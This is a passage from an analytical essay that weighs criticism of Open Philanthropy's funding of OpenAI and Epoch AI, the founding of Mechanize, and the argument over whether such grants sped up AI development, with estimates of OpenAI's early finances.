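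### Critics of the wider movement

*Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (Gebru, 2022) argues that the effective altruism movement was driving the AI research agenda and "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems" in the name of safety. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, published it in December 2022, while a scandal over the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was damaging the movement's reputation. She argued that the harm the movement had done in AI got less attention. Her criticism covers much more than one funder's grants, since it is aimed at the whole movement, which she describes as overwhelmingly white and male and based largely in Oxford and Silicon Valley.

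AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that studies how automated systems affect society, objects that the focus on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Its evidence includes the $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to alignment-focused safety research. This is a complaint about opportunity cost. A grant that only uses up money and attention may be worth 0 when another would have been worth +10, but it isn't a harmful miss. Gebru's accusation is more serious because she says the movement helped spread the harmful systems.

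More recently, the philosopher Émile Torres called Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and warned in September that its expected stock market listing would bring the effective altruism movement billions of dollars (*Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, 2026). In November, Williams argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026) that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI. He wants humanists to take the lead instead.

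Torres is openly hostile to effective altruism and describes it as a dangerous cult, but the concern about conflicts of interest doesn't depend on that view. Honest estimates of the harm from speeding up AI can fall almost anywhere, so friendships and money can easily influence them. People whose friends run an AI company, or whose cause stands to gain from its shares, have a reason to hope that the harm is small. That doesn't show that their estimate is wrong, but it makes the estimate weak evidence in their favour.

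### Which claims depend on each other

The point about venture capital and the ten-grant sum do not depend on facts about AI, because anyone who records a −150 as 0 will get the wrong total. The two curses explain how sensible people could approve a harmful grant without realizing it, but critics still have to identify one. To do that, they need evidence that the money sped up AI or did damage in some other way.

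Fowler needs such evidence too, as well as the argument that inside influence had little chance of working. If the board seat achieved nothing and the money had no effect on OpenAI's pace or reputation, Open Philanthropy wasted $30 million. Hits-based giving openly accepts that kind of failure, and it would be strange to bar people from the field for it. His conclusion is much more plausible if the grant failed and also did harm.

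Gebru's charge also depends on the grants having sped up AI development, but she doesn't need to believe that AI could escape human control, because the harm AI systems do now is enough to support it. AlgorithmWatch's complaint would hold even if the grants hadn't sped up anything. Williams could be right about the conflicts of interest even if every grant had turned out harmless.

These objections can't simply be added together. Fowler thinks the funder worried too little about machines that could kill everyone, while AlgorithmWatch thinks such machines already get too much attention. If superintelligence is distant or fanciful, bringing it a month closer does very little harm, and the largest harm in Fowler's case shrinks towards zero.

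## The funders' case for taking the risk

Fowler's post started a long argument on LessWrong, and the replies contain much of the case for Open Philanthropy. The most prominent reply came from Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research. He quoted the passage where Open Philanthropy justified the grant by the partnership, and took it to mean that the funder had not been trying to speed OpenAI up. He then asked Fowler why the grant was bad, since showing that OpenAI is bad would not be enough to show that. If OpenAI would have done the same harm without the grant, even a small chance of preventing some of it might have been worth $30 million.

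Fowler agreed that the grant was not meant to speed up OpenAI. He objected that the board had failed to remove Altman and that the money could have done more elsewhere. He roughly estimated that it would have funded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety groups, for about ten years. Shlegeris replied that prediction markets in November 2023 had given a good chance that Altman would stay out, and that if he had, Fowler would probably not have called the board's influence underwhelming.

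This is a good answer to Fowler, who accepted that he was calling the grant obviously bad given what was known at the time, but it is a weaker argument that the grant was good. Traders in the markets were judging a board on which four of six directors had just voted against Altman. In 2017 Open Philanthropy was paying for one vote and could not know who would hold the others.

A grant made for a good purpose can still have side effects that count against it, just as a dam built to generate electricity can flood villages. Open Philanthropy believed the money would do some good even without the board seat, which suggested to another reader that its staff did want OpenAI to go faster or do better.

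In an earlier exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, one defender said that if the grant made the AI race 0.001% faster but made OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, it would be "an amazingly good trade", though he thought the real speed-up was much larger. His opponent guessed that a 0.1% speed-up would do more harm than the 5% would do good, but admitted that a decent counterargument could change his mind. Over ten years, 0.001% is less than an hour and 0.1% is about four days.

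Another reader on LessWrong still thought $30 million was a fair price for a board seat at what became a leading AI company. The reader believed the mistake came later, when people who cared about safety did too little to keep their seats. But a majority of directors could remove any member, so the seat was insecure from the start, and a careful funder would have paid less for it.

### A better lab than the likely replacement

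Karnofsky has defended OpenAI, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it was probably much more interested in the risks of advanced AI than the company that might otherwise have taken its place.

In July 2025, after joining Anthropic, he gave a broader version of the argument in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He thought that if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, because plenty of other people want to win the race and would take over the investment and much of the talent. The world would also lose the benefits of a careful lab at the frontier, which can develop cheap safety measures for its rivals to copy, try out rules that governments could later impose, and gather evidence about what the most advanced systems can do.

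Carlsmith made a similar comparison in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, when he changed employers in November 2025. He expected Anthropic to do more good than harm, even counting its part in intensifying the race and bringing powerful AI closer. He felt worse about the industry when he pictured it without Anthropic. But he was less sure of this than he wanted to be. Both men had chosen to work for the lab they were defending, and Karnofsky has a large financial stake in it through his wife.

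The case for funding a careful lab is strongest if it replaces a careless one. Suppose a careless lab would do 100 units of harm and a careful one 60. Replacing the careless lab would prevent 40 units of harm. If both operate, the careful lab has to cut its rival's harm by more than 60 units to reduce total harm. Some critics think Anthropic has simply added another competitor to the race.

The argument is also weaker for 2017 than for 2025. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky, suggested that restraint might have spread more easily around 2019, when there were fewer top labs and their leaders worried more about the technology. Karnofsky agreed that a withdrawal ten years earlier would have slowed progress more, though he still expected a moderate effect. He also thought the delay would have been less useful then, because people were not doing much with the time.

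That last point is weaker than it sounds, because a year's delay in 2017 would have pushed back everything after it. The extra year would come just before dangerous systems arrived, when many more people would be working on safety. Karnofsky's point is stronger if safety researchers need advanced models to study, since a delay would then slow their work too.

*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises engineers never to work at a frontier lab, arguing that no lab is on track to solve the hard problems of alignment, however much it emphasises them. If every lab would end in the same catastrophe, a lab with better intentions has no advantage, and speeding up the race only brings the catastrophe sooner. The replacement argument therefore requires some confidence that a careful lab can change the outcome.

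Even if OpenAI was better than its likely replacement, Open Philanthropy can take credit for keeping out a worse company only if the grant helped OpenAI survive or grow. In that case, Open Philanthropy would also share the blame for any AI development that OpenAI sped up.

A funder could excuse a grant to almost any lab by arguing that a more reckless company would otherwise have taken the lab's place. Nobody can observe that company, so the funder can assume it would have been reckless enough to justify the grant. The same argument could justify funding OpenAI, then Anthropic as a safer OpenAI, and then whatever lab Anthropic's unhappy staff might start. To guard against this, a funder could write down, before making the grant, which competitor it expects the lab to displace and what it expects the lab to do differently.

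### How fear of blame changes a funder's choices

Some of Fowler's readers wanted everyone who had promoted working with AI companies to retire. Another reader asked whether this would discourage leaders from making bets that are likely to fail but good on average.

In *All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies*, a page that collects his contributions to LessWrong, Collman argued that turning down a proposal is also a bet. When a funder rejects a project that would have done enormous good, nobody complains because the project never happens, whereas everyone can see who paid for a project that does damage. A leader who wants to look competent therefore has a reason to make safe grants and hope nobody notices the missed opportunities.

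Suppose a grant officer has to choose between two projects. The safe one is certain to do 10 units of good. The risky one has a 20% chance of doing 200 units of good, a 70% chance of doing nothing and a 10% chance of doing 50 units of harm. If it does harm, she will lose her job, which matters as much to her as 300 units of good.

| | Safe grant | Risky grant |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value to the world | 10 | 40 − 5 = 35 |
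| Officer's expected cost from blame | 0 | 0.1 × 300 = 30 |
| Value as the officer sees it | 10 | 5 |

The grant officer picks the safe grant to protect her job. Her record looks perfect, but the risky grant would have produced 25 more units of expected good. Even an officer who didn't care about her career might do the same if she thought a worse person would replace her. Dismissals would also leave fewer officers willing to take risks, because those who took them would be the most likely to be fired.

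Collman suspects that most technical safety work does more harm than good, and he probably would not have made the OpenAI grant himself. But he thought Open Philanthropy's main failing in recent years had been making too few uncertain bets, and that it did not need another reason for caution.

Criticism may influence funders. When discussing areas he had stopped funding, Moskovitz explained that by "attack surface" he had meant attacks from effective altruists, who wanted to debate where he drew the line. This is thin evidence, since a donor can find criticism tiresome without letting it decide what he funds.

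Blame can also prevent bad grants. If the possible harm in the example is 500 units instead of 50, the risky grant's expected value falls to 40 − 50 = −10, and fear for her job leads the officer to reject it, which is the right choice. An officer who had no such fear and counted the harm as zero would calculate a value of +40 and approve the grant.

The incentive argument therefore applies to a funder that weighed the dangers sensibly and was unlucky, but not to one that was careless. Collman similarly distinguished wasting money in ways that are hard to justify to outsiders from funding something whose large negative impact was clear in advance. He wanted anyone seeking to punish the second to make clear that they would not punish the first. It is hard to tell bad luck from carelessness years later, because people who know how a decision turned out tend to think the result was easier to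 predict than it was.

A distant penalty might have little effect on funders. One reader doubted that anyone making a grant in 2017 would worry about people banding together to exclude them seven years later. If that reader is right, Fowler's rule would not have prevented the OpenAI grant, and it would not make future funders timid. Another reader replied that people often worry about how a decision will affect their professional reputation. That seems right, and it makes both effects more plausible.

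A funder that refused every grant that might backfire could fund almost nothing in AI safety. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that even research on detecting deceptive AI could do great damage if it gave people false confidence or drew them away from a better approach. He thought the chance that such work helps in the very long run was above 50% but below 51%.

But odds like these also undermine large claims about expected value. If a project would do either 100 units of good or 100 units of harm, and has a 51% chance of doing good, its expected value is 51 − 49 = 2 units. Karnofsky's uncertainty about the effects of AI work is therefore a reason to expect less from future grants, as well as a reason to forgive those that went wrong.

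### Investigating without blame

One reader thought Fowler was looking for scapegoats and called for a detailed investigation instead. Investigators would learn most if the people who made the grant helped them, but people who expect to lose their positions have good reason to say little.

The reader quoted Google's guidance on reviewing failures in its computer systems. Reviewers assume that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. They then ask why that information was wrong or incomplete, and change the system so that the next person can do better. Google borrowed the approach from healthcare and aviation, where mistakes can kill, and credits it with reducing outages. The reader added that people who have made a serious mistake have usually learned from it, and that a field that removes its leaders after every error will always have inexperienced ones.

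However, nobody has the authority over a private funder that an engineering manager or an air crash investigator has. The manager can order a review, read the computer logs and fix the fault, and the investigator can examine the wreckage even if the pilot won't talk. When a critic asked who Karnofsky and Christiano were accountable to, the reader who had proposed the investigation conceded that this changed things. The reader said a demand for an investigation or an apology would have been more reasonable than Fowler's demand.

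Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant informally each year and in more depth after three years. Before renewing it, staff meant to ask whether OpenAI had become "a significant positive force" for reducing AI risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one. Those are good questions for a blameless review, but the funder would have been judging its own decision. An outside reviewer with access to the funder's records would be more credible, and could publish what went wrong without saying whose fault it was. The reviewer would still need OpenAI's cooperation to find out what Karnofsky did on the board.

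A review that doesn't assign blame can still lead to someone losing a responsibility. Another reader said that a friend might be excellent at research but bad at negotiating with experienced adversaries. If an investigation found that an adviser had misjudged OpenAI's leaders and was likely to make similar mistakes again, the funder could, without accusing the adviser of wrongdoing, stop asking them to assess companies.

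### Judging leaders by how they treated dissent

One reader proposed that when a decision turns out very badly, its makers should be judged by how they treated people who disagreed, rather than all being removed. Under this rule, leaders who made opponents look stupid or used influence to stop their views from spreading should go, while those who admitted that it was a hard call and took the objections seriously could stay. If the objections were too faint to need suppressing, everyone else was partly responsible for the mistake.

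Knowledge at Wharton's *Strong Leaders Encourage Dissent and Gain Commitment*, an article about business decisions, warns that when people don't feel free to disagree, "critical assumptions remain untested". People are especially likely to say "yes" to powerful and successful leaders even when they disagree.

By this standard, Open Philanthropy's public conduct in 2017 looks fairly good. It explained an unusual grant, disclosed awkward relationships and said it might come to disagree with OpenAI. One of its open critics, Hoffman, argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that wealthy people worried about AI had given money to people they trusted, who used it to make the problem worse. There is no public sign that the funder tried to silence him.

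Open Philanthropy's choice of advisers looks worse. A reader compared the OpenAI grant with one to MIRI, whose theoretical research had little to do with mainstream machine learning. Open Philanthropy consulted four technical advisers on the MIRI grant, all of whom had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it, so they were likely to be sceptical. It didn't seem to have consulted similarly sceptical advisers on the OpenAI grant, and two of its technical advisers worked for OpenAI.

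The rule also works badly when people keep their doubts to themselves. One reader, a newcomer to the field around the time of the grant, would probably have opposed giving money to a lab like OpenAI, but wouldn't have said so with much conviction, because respected people seemed likely to have good reasons they couldn't share. In a small field with one dominant funder, others may stay quiet because they hope for a grant. A leader can then satisfy the rule without hearing a serious objection. In his 2016 essay, Karnofsky set a higher standard by telling staff to seek out the best counterarguments, and the choice of advisers for the OpenAI grant is harder to defend by that standard.

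## Epoch AI, Mechanize and the view that faster AI is good

Fowler and most of the people who responded to him agreed that bringing powerful AI closer is dangerous. The best-known defenders of a third position, that faster AI is good, are Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who left Epoch AI to found Mechanize. If they are right, any speedup a grant caused was a benefit, whatever the funder intended.

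### Epoch's grants and its mathematics benchmark

Besiroglu co-founded Epoch in 2022 with Jaime Sevilla, its director, and others. Open Philanthropy gave it $1,960,000 that year to investigate trends in machine learning and forecast transformative AI, and another $6,922,565 in April 2023. A third grant of $4,132,488 over two years followed in February 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Epoch AI* (2025). The three grants, all for general support, total about $13 million.

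Open Philanthropy counted this as work on the risks of advanced AI, presumably because people who plan defences against dangerous systems want to know how many years they have. But a company deciding what to build can use the same forecasts. The public descriptions of the grants mention understanding the pace of progress and its economic effects, but not slowing progress down.

Epoch had annoyed some of its supporters before anyone left to start a company. In November 2024 it released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. In December, when OpenAI announced a record score, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the test. OpenAI could also see most of the problems and solutions, although Epoch held some back. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. Besiroglu admitted in January 2025 that Epoch should have been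 more open with them. He said that Epoch's contract had barred it from naming OpenAI sooner, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems.

The secrecy was bad for trust in Epoch, but it doesn't show that the benchmark sped anything up. Separately, some critics worry that a lab can work on a weakness much more easily once somebody has measured it. One of them thinks Open Philanthropy is partly to blame for funding an organisation that builds such tests. But OpenAI paid for this test, so Open Philanthropy contributed mainly by keeping Epoch running.

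### What Mechanize sells

The three founders announced Mechanize in April 2025. Barnett had already left Epoch, and the other two planned to stay for about another month, according to *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025). The company called its potential market "absurdly large", since workers around the world earn about $60 trillion a year. Besiroglu told the New York Times that the founders wanted a fully automated economy "as fast as possible", a phrase The Algorithmic Bridge quoted in the title of its article *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job ‘as Fast as Possible’*.

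Mechanize builds environments for reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts a task many times and shifts towards whatever earned a high score. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) explains that each environment consists of a prompt, a working codebase and a grader that checks the result. The prompt might ask for a new feature in an online shop, and the grader would test whether the feature works and the shop still takes orders. Mechanize started with software because code is easy to grade.

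A benchmark also needs tasks and a way to grade them, so people who had built benchmarks at Epoch were well prepared for this work. But labs use benchmarks to measure a model's ability, whereas they use environments to improve the model. Mechanize told job applicants in *Junior Software Engineer* (2026) that it sells "to the leading AI labs".

Mechanize's early investors included Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Welcome to the Jungle, a job site, also lists Marcus Abramovitch, who gives heavily to animal welfare charities. Abramovitch said that he invested only because he expected a good return, and that the founders had no trouble raising money, so his investment replaced part of somebody else's. In April 2026 the company raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million. Distill Intelligence's *Latest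 Mechanize News & Updates* lists Adam D'Angelo, who voted with Toner to dismiss Altman in 2023, among the investors in that round.

Business Insider reported in August 2026 that Google was in talks to pay more than $1.5 billion to hire some of Mechanize's roughly 35 staff and license its technology. Google completed the deal by September, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind in August, and more than ten Mechanize engineers reportedly moved there too. The final price is unclear. Sina expected Mechanize to continue its other business under a new chief executive.

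Sevilla said in 2025 that he had passed up chances to join major labs because he thought his work at Epoch did more good. Open Philanthropy's two-year grant runs until early 2027, so it has been helping to pay for that work throughout 2026.

### The case for speed

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that full automation is desirable and that nobody can prevent it. A better vacuum cleaner helps one person clean a room faster, but a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. If machines could do every job, including those of scientists and engineers, the number of workers would no longer limit how much the world could produce or invent. The founders expect great material abundance, relief from chronic pain, and medical cures that could greatly lengthen the lives of billions of people alive today.

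On this view, delaying AI means that people die whom it could have saved. About 60 million people die each year. If full automation would produce cures that prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths. But speeding AI up by a year would also leave less time to make it safe. With about 8 billion people alive, a rise of 0.4 percentage points in the chance that AI kills everyone would mean 32 million more deaths on average, slightly more than the cures would prevent. Someone who thinks the extra year changes the risk by much less than that should want AI sooner.

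If the calculation includes future generations, even a tiny increase in the risk of extinction could outweigh the benefit of getting cures a year sooner. Extinction would deprive all those generations of their lives, while a year's delay would do them little harm. Many people in AI safety count future generations, so they could accept everything the founders say about medicine and still want to wait.

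Sevilla was unusually explicit about the same trade-off. He would not wait a hundred years to reduce the chance that AI is bad for the world from 15% to 1%, because almost everyone he knows would be dead by then. He would seriously consider the wait if it cut the risk by a factor of 100. He added that he didn't think the world faced this choice.

Sevilla also said that he "selfishly" cared about himself, his friends and his family, and that it could matter a lot to his older relatives whether explosive growth came in 10 years or 20. This dismayed some effective altruists, whose movement asks people to weigh everyone's interests equally. A defender replied that Epoch could not help Sevilla's relatives without helping everyone else alive, much as a politician can want a better world for her children without favouring them. That is mostly right, but older people have more to gain from speed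 than younger people, who have more time to wait for a safer version. Someone thinking mainly of elderly relatives could therefore accept more risk than a child would want.

### How Sevilla and Epoch differ from the founders

Critics often treated Epoch, Mechanize and the view that faster AI is good as if they were the same. Sevilla supports faster AI on balance and is not very worried about a violent AI takeover, but he worries about the concentration of power and about people gradually losing their influence over society. He said he had helped start Epoch to get better evidence on AI risk, and had become more sceptical of the risk as he learned more. He stressed that these were his own opinions and that Epoch's staff held a range of views. Sevilla disagreed with *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two well-known warnings about rapid AI progress, but both relied heavily on Epoch's research.

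Epoch as an organisation took no position on whether AI development should speed up. It reposted the Mechanize announcement and wished the founders luck, which some readers took as an endorsement. This could equally have been politeness to departing colleagues.

### Objections to the case for speed

Barnett and colleagues argue from the history of inventions that full automation is inevitable. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, working an ocean apart, discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. The Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, currency and tax collectors. Barnett and colleagues conclude that societies discover technologies in roughly the same order whatever they choose. They accept that the United States nearly gave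 up nuclear power, but point out that it could use coal and gas instead, whereas countries kept building nuclear weapons because these had no substitute.

This is decent evidence that somebody will eventually build any very useful technology, but little evidence about when. Barnett and colleagues accept that bans and barriers can cause delay, and they urge engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", which would be pointless if the date were fixed. They also estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it. A two-year delay would be very valuable to people who want more time for safety research.

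The order of inventions may also be less fixed than the founders think. Luke Drago, co-founder of the startup Workshop Labs, answered their essay in a guest post for the Cosmos Institute. He argues that "differential tech development is achievable", meaning people can speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. A society that will one day have both engineered viruses and good vaccines would much rather have the vaccines first.

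The founders also disagree with AI safety researchers about the danger itself. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution, which shaped humans to have children but left them with desires that led many to use contraception. The founders reply that training adjusts a model's inner workings far more finely than evolution adjusts an animal's, so developers should have more control over the model's goals. They think the bad behaviour of current models resembles human failings, and that developers have made each generation safer by fixing the problems of the last.

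One critic of the essay accepted that practice on weak models helps. But the critic thought it didn't show what would happen the first time a model is strong enough to take over, when developers may not get a second attempt if they fail. The founders' evidence covers systems that were too weak to take over, whatever their goals, so it is only a limited reason to lower the estimate of danger.

Full automation could also go badly without any takeover. According to Dyos, Besiroglu has argued that wages might rise in jobs that AI cannot do, and that even if wages fell, people also receive rents, dividends and welfare payments. But many people own very little, and welfare depends on governments continuing to pay it. Another critic argued that the powerful trade with workers partly because they need their labour. If they no longer needed it, they might find it easier to take what people own than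 to bargain with them. Sevilla has a similar worry about people losing influence, so his own position partly supports this objection.

### Whether the founders misused grant money

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, told Besiroglu on X, "You are a traitor." Other critics accused the founders of taking money for AI safety and using the results to build a company that would make AI more capable.

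Barnett called the accusation false. He wrote that he had never taken money earmarked for slowing AI and used it to accelerate AI. He said Mechanize was a new organisation with separate funding and did not plan on "meaningfully making use of benchmarks, datasets, or tools" from his previous jobs. Chris Leong, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum who had criticised the founders, thought "meaningfully" left a lot open to interpretation. Barnett replied that people were treating an accusation as credible without any evidence.

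Barnett has the stronger case in this exchange. One critic wrote that Open Philanthropy "basically" funded Mechanize, but agreed to correct the statement when another reader challenged it. The critic had seen a claim that the founders did closely related work while still at Epoch, but could find only their research on the effects of automation. The critic also read another tweet as implying that Mechanize had bought intellectual property from Epoch. Even if it had, a sale at a fair price would have brought money into Epoch, so the question would be whether the price was fair.

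Open Philanthropy's grants probably helped Mechanize indirectly, by paying for some of the thinking behind it. Epoch published an essay while Mechanize's founders were there, arguing that most of AI's value would come from broad automation, and Barnett later described Mechanize as a bet on that view. But the essay was public, and the grants were for research on the economic effects of AI.

### What the founders owed their former funder

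Barnett also rejected the idea that an employee must permanently follow the wishes of whoever once funded his employer, arguing that people change jobs and their minds. As far as he knew, the grant that paid his salary had never mentioned slowing AI down.

One reader thought this answered a weaker version of the complaint, because an obligation can be temporary. Governments often restrict what officials may do for a time after they leave, partly to avoid even the appearance that they used public service for private gain. The reader imagined a lawyer who learns her trade and builds a reputation at an environmental charity, then goes straight to a timber company for a much larger salary. Her old colleagues might reasonably feel betrayed even if she took no documents with her. But the reader would probably have said that Barnett did not break any such norm.

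Epoch's job was to measure AI progress, whereas a lawyer's is to fight for one side, so a closer comparison might be an economist who leaves a national statistics office for an investment bank. People may be sorry to lose her, but they seldom call her a traitor. *You Better Mechanize*, a post on LessWrong, describes Epoch as an AI safety organisation, while other readers said it had never taken a side. Epoch had raised money and advertised jobs on the Effective Altruism Forum, so donors could easily have assumed that it shared their fears about AI. But Barnett had argued openly against the usual case for AI risk while he worked there, so he did not deceive funders about his disagreement. Nobody has shown that he or Mechanize's other founders broke a promise.

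It is also unclear whether Open Philanthropy wanted AI to slow down. Leong thought it was fairer to say that it wanted to understand AI trends without accidentally contributing to capabilities. Some of its opponents are much surer that it wanted a slowdown. In *INVESTIGATION*, an article for the student-run Stanford Review, Wang (2026) accuses effective altruists of coordinating a campaign for a government-mandated slowdown. Wang points to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter from 1,300 employees of American frontier labs, which two nonprofits helped to organise. A leader of one of them also advises a forecasting institute that gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Such connections show that people in a small field know each other, but not that the funder was behind the letter. Wang's charge and the charge of acceleration could also both be true, since a funder might try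 to slow AI down and speed it up by mistake.

### The cost to trust

Leong called the founding of Mechanize "a massive burning of the commons" because it gave funders and colleagues a reason to be suspicious of the next person who doubts that human-level AI is near. This is his main objection, and it does not depend on anyone having broken a promise. A group that forecasts AI progress needs staff who disagree with one another, or it will tend to confirm what its funders already believe. One of Mechanize's founders, for example, thought human-level AI was 30 to 40 years away, much later than many people in AI safety expect. Leong wanted forecasters to be able to hire people like that, and others to be able to share information with them freely.

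He expected Epoch to find fundraising harder as a result, even though its research was very good. He also argued that employers should consider what people might do after leaving, because they keep the skills and standing they gain from the job.

Another reader thought Epoch could not both employ people who doubted the dangers of AI and keep its staff from starting AI companies, as Leong wanted. Some of the sceptics would see nothing wrong with starting one. If Epoch hired only people who would never do so, its staff would already fear AI, and its forecasts would lean the same way. Leong replied that researchers could disagree about the facts and still agree to avoid certain conflicts of interest. Some people do fit that description, such as someone who expects powerful AI to take decades but still thinks it dangerous. But a norm, grant condition or contract clause strong enough to stop a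 determined founder would probably also put off many of the sceptics Leong wanted to keep.

Money can also bias judgement. One reader worried that optimists about AI can easily find well-paid work that depends on their staying optimistic. In a discussion on *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, one participant suspected that Mechanize's founders had grown more favourable to an AI-dominated future over time, while another believed that they had held similar views well before the company existed. If the second participant is right, their views led them to the company. The prospect of profit then can't explain how they formed those views, though it could still make them slower to change their minds.

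One person proposed that Epoch return or pass on any unspent donations if its views had changed since it raised them. They argued that a progressive campaign group that moved to the centre should not spend progressives' money on its new cause. If Epoch spent its February 2025 grant evenly over two years, about $3.8 million of it remained when Mechanize launched. But the same person conceded that Epoch's views had shifted less than the campaign group's, and that donors may have received exactly the forecasts they paid for. That seems a good reason for Epoch to keep the money, since it was still doing the research that the grant described and the people who had changed course were leaving.

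### Whether Mechanize does harm

When Mechanize launched, one forum reader thought it strange to worry about the company, since most startups with wild ambitions fail. The reader cited Vicarious, which Open Philanthropy had considered a possible third leading AI lab in 2017. The journalist Kevin Roose doubted that Mechanize's method would work well for jobs where success is hard to measure.

Google's interest makes the company harder to dismiss. Google offered more than $1.5 billion for a licence and part of a small staff, so it presumably expects better models from the deal. The price doesn't show how much sooner those models will arrive, or how much of the work Google could have done itself or bought elsewhere. Google was also trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic in coding, so the deal might intensify the race even if it didn't make the best models better at first.

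Defenders say that companies usually create far more value than they keep, and that better coding tools are useful to many people. A critic replied that nobody could automate the whole economy without also giving labs a faster route to superhuman AI researchers. Mechanize's choice to begin with software strengthens this point, because writing software is a large part of AI research, and someone who wanted to automate ordinary work without affecting AI research would have started with almost any other kind of work.

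Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who fears that AI could kill everyone, wrote in *You Better Mechanize* that he could see why the founders started Mechanize, given what they believed. He thought those beliefs were wrong, especially the ideas that human-level AI was fairly far off and that its problems would be easy to solve. A funder who shares his fears should count Mechanize as a harm, even if the founders acted honestly. How much of that harm the funder should attribute to its own grants depends on what the three founders would have done without Epoch. Besiroglu had been a research scientist at MIT, and he and Barnett had worked for the forecasting site Metaculus. They might well have started an AI company anyway, though perhaps later and with a weaker reputation.

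## Whether the money sped up AI

Whether Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI brought powerful AI closer depends on what would have happened without it, and the same is true of the grants to Epoch. Even if OpenAI sped up the whole field, the grant may not have sped up OpenAI.

### How to trace a speed-up to a grant

A grant brings powerful AI closer only if it changes what the recipient does, the recipient's work moves the whole field forward, and rivals were not about to do the same thing. An estimate can follow those steps:

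Acceleration = (time the recipient gains × its effect on the field) − what rivals would have supplied anyway

Suppose a grant lets a lab reach its results six months early, and the lab produces about a fifth of the advances that everyone builds on. The field then moves forward by about a fifth of six months, or 36 days. If rivals would have made three-quarters of that progress anyway, the grant has brought AI about nine days closer.

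Altman told Musk in May 2015 that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Even if he was right, funding a lab still speeds up AI to the extent that the lab makes advances sooner than its rivals would have.

### OpenAI's early finances

ProPublica's *Openai Inc* collects the nonprofit's tax filings, which give these totals:

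| Year | Contributions | Expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $3.3 million |

Expenses fell sharply in 2019, presumably because OpenAI's new company took over most of the work. The contributions add up to $130.5 million. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) puts the total for the first four years at about $137 million. Open Philanthropy's grant was 23% of the first total and 22% of the second. Open Philanthropy gave nearly as much as Musk, who testified to giving roughly $38 million in quarterly donations and rent, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI says it raised more than $90 million from donors other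 than Musk. The grant was about a third of that.

The grant was even more important at first. A $10 million instalment would have covered 35% of OpenAI's spending in 2017. A widely repeated figure for its cloud computing that year is $7.9 million, or 28% of expenses, so the instalment could have covered that and left about $2 million for salaries.

Open Philanthropy may also have paid the grant faster than it had announced. According to OpenAI's *Schedule O*, a supplement to its 2018 tax return, an unnamed donor pledged $20 million in 2017 and paid it in 2018. That is exactly what remained of the grant after the first $10 million. The match could be a coincidence, since Open Philanthropy had promised three yearly payments. But if the $20 million came from Open Philanthropy, the grant supplied 36% of the money OpenAI raised in those two years.

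OpenAI began 2018 with only $6.5 million in cash, according to Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, a breakdown of the 2018 filing. That would have lasted about six weeks at the rate it spent money that year. It also owed $3 million to its own officers, directors or senior staff. Without $10 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017, it would have run out of cash before the end of that year unless it had raised more elsewhere, borrowed more or spent less.

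OpenAI was also short of computing power. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that it had 600 GPUs, the chips that train AI models, and estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published. The grant could have paid for all of that. But Sutskever thought the hardware for AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, would cost up to $10 billion, and the grant was 0.3% of that.

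Both comparisons are fair. $30 million was trivial next to OpenAI's ambitions, but a lab could still do important work with much less. Training GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020 and later developed into ChatGPT, cost $4.6 million according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, or less than half of one instalment.

### What OpenAI would have done without the grant

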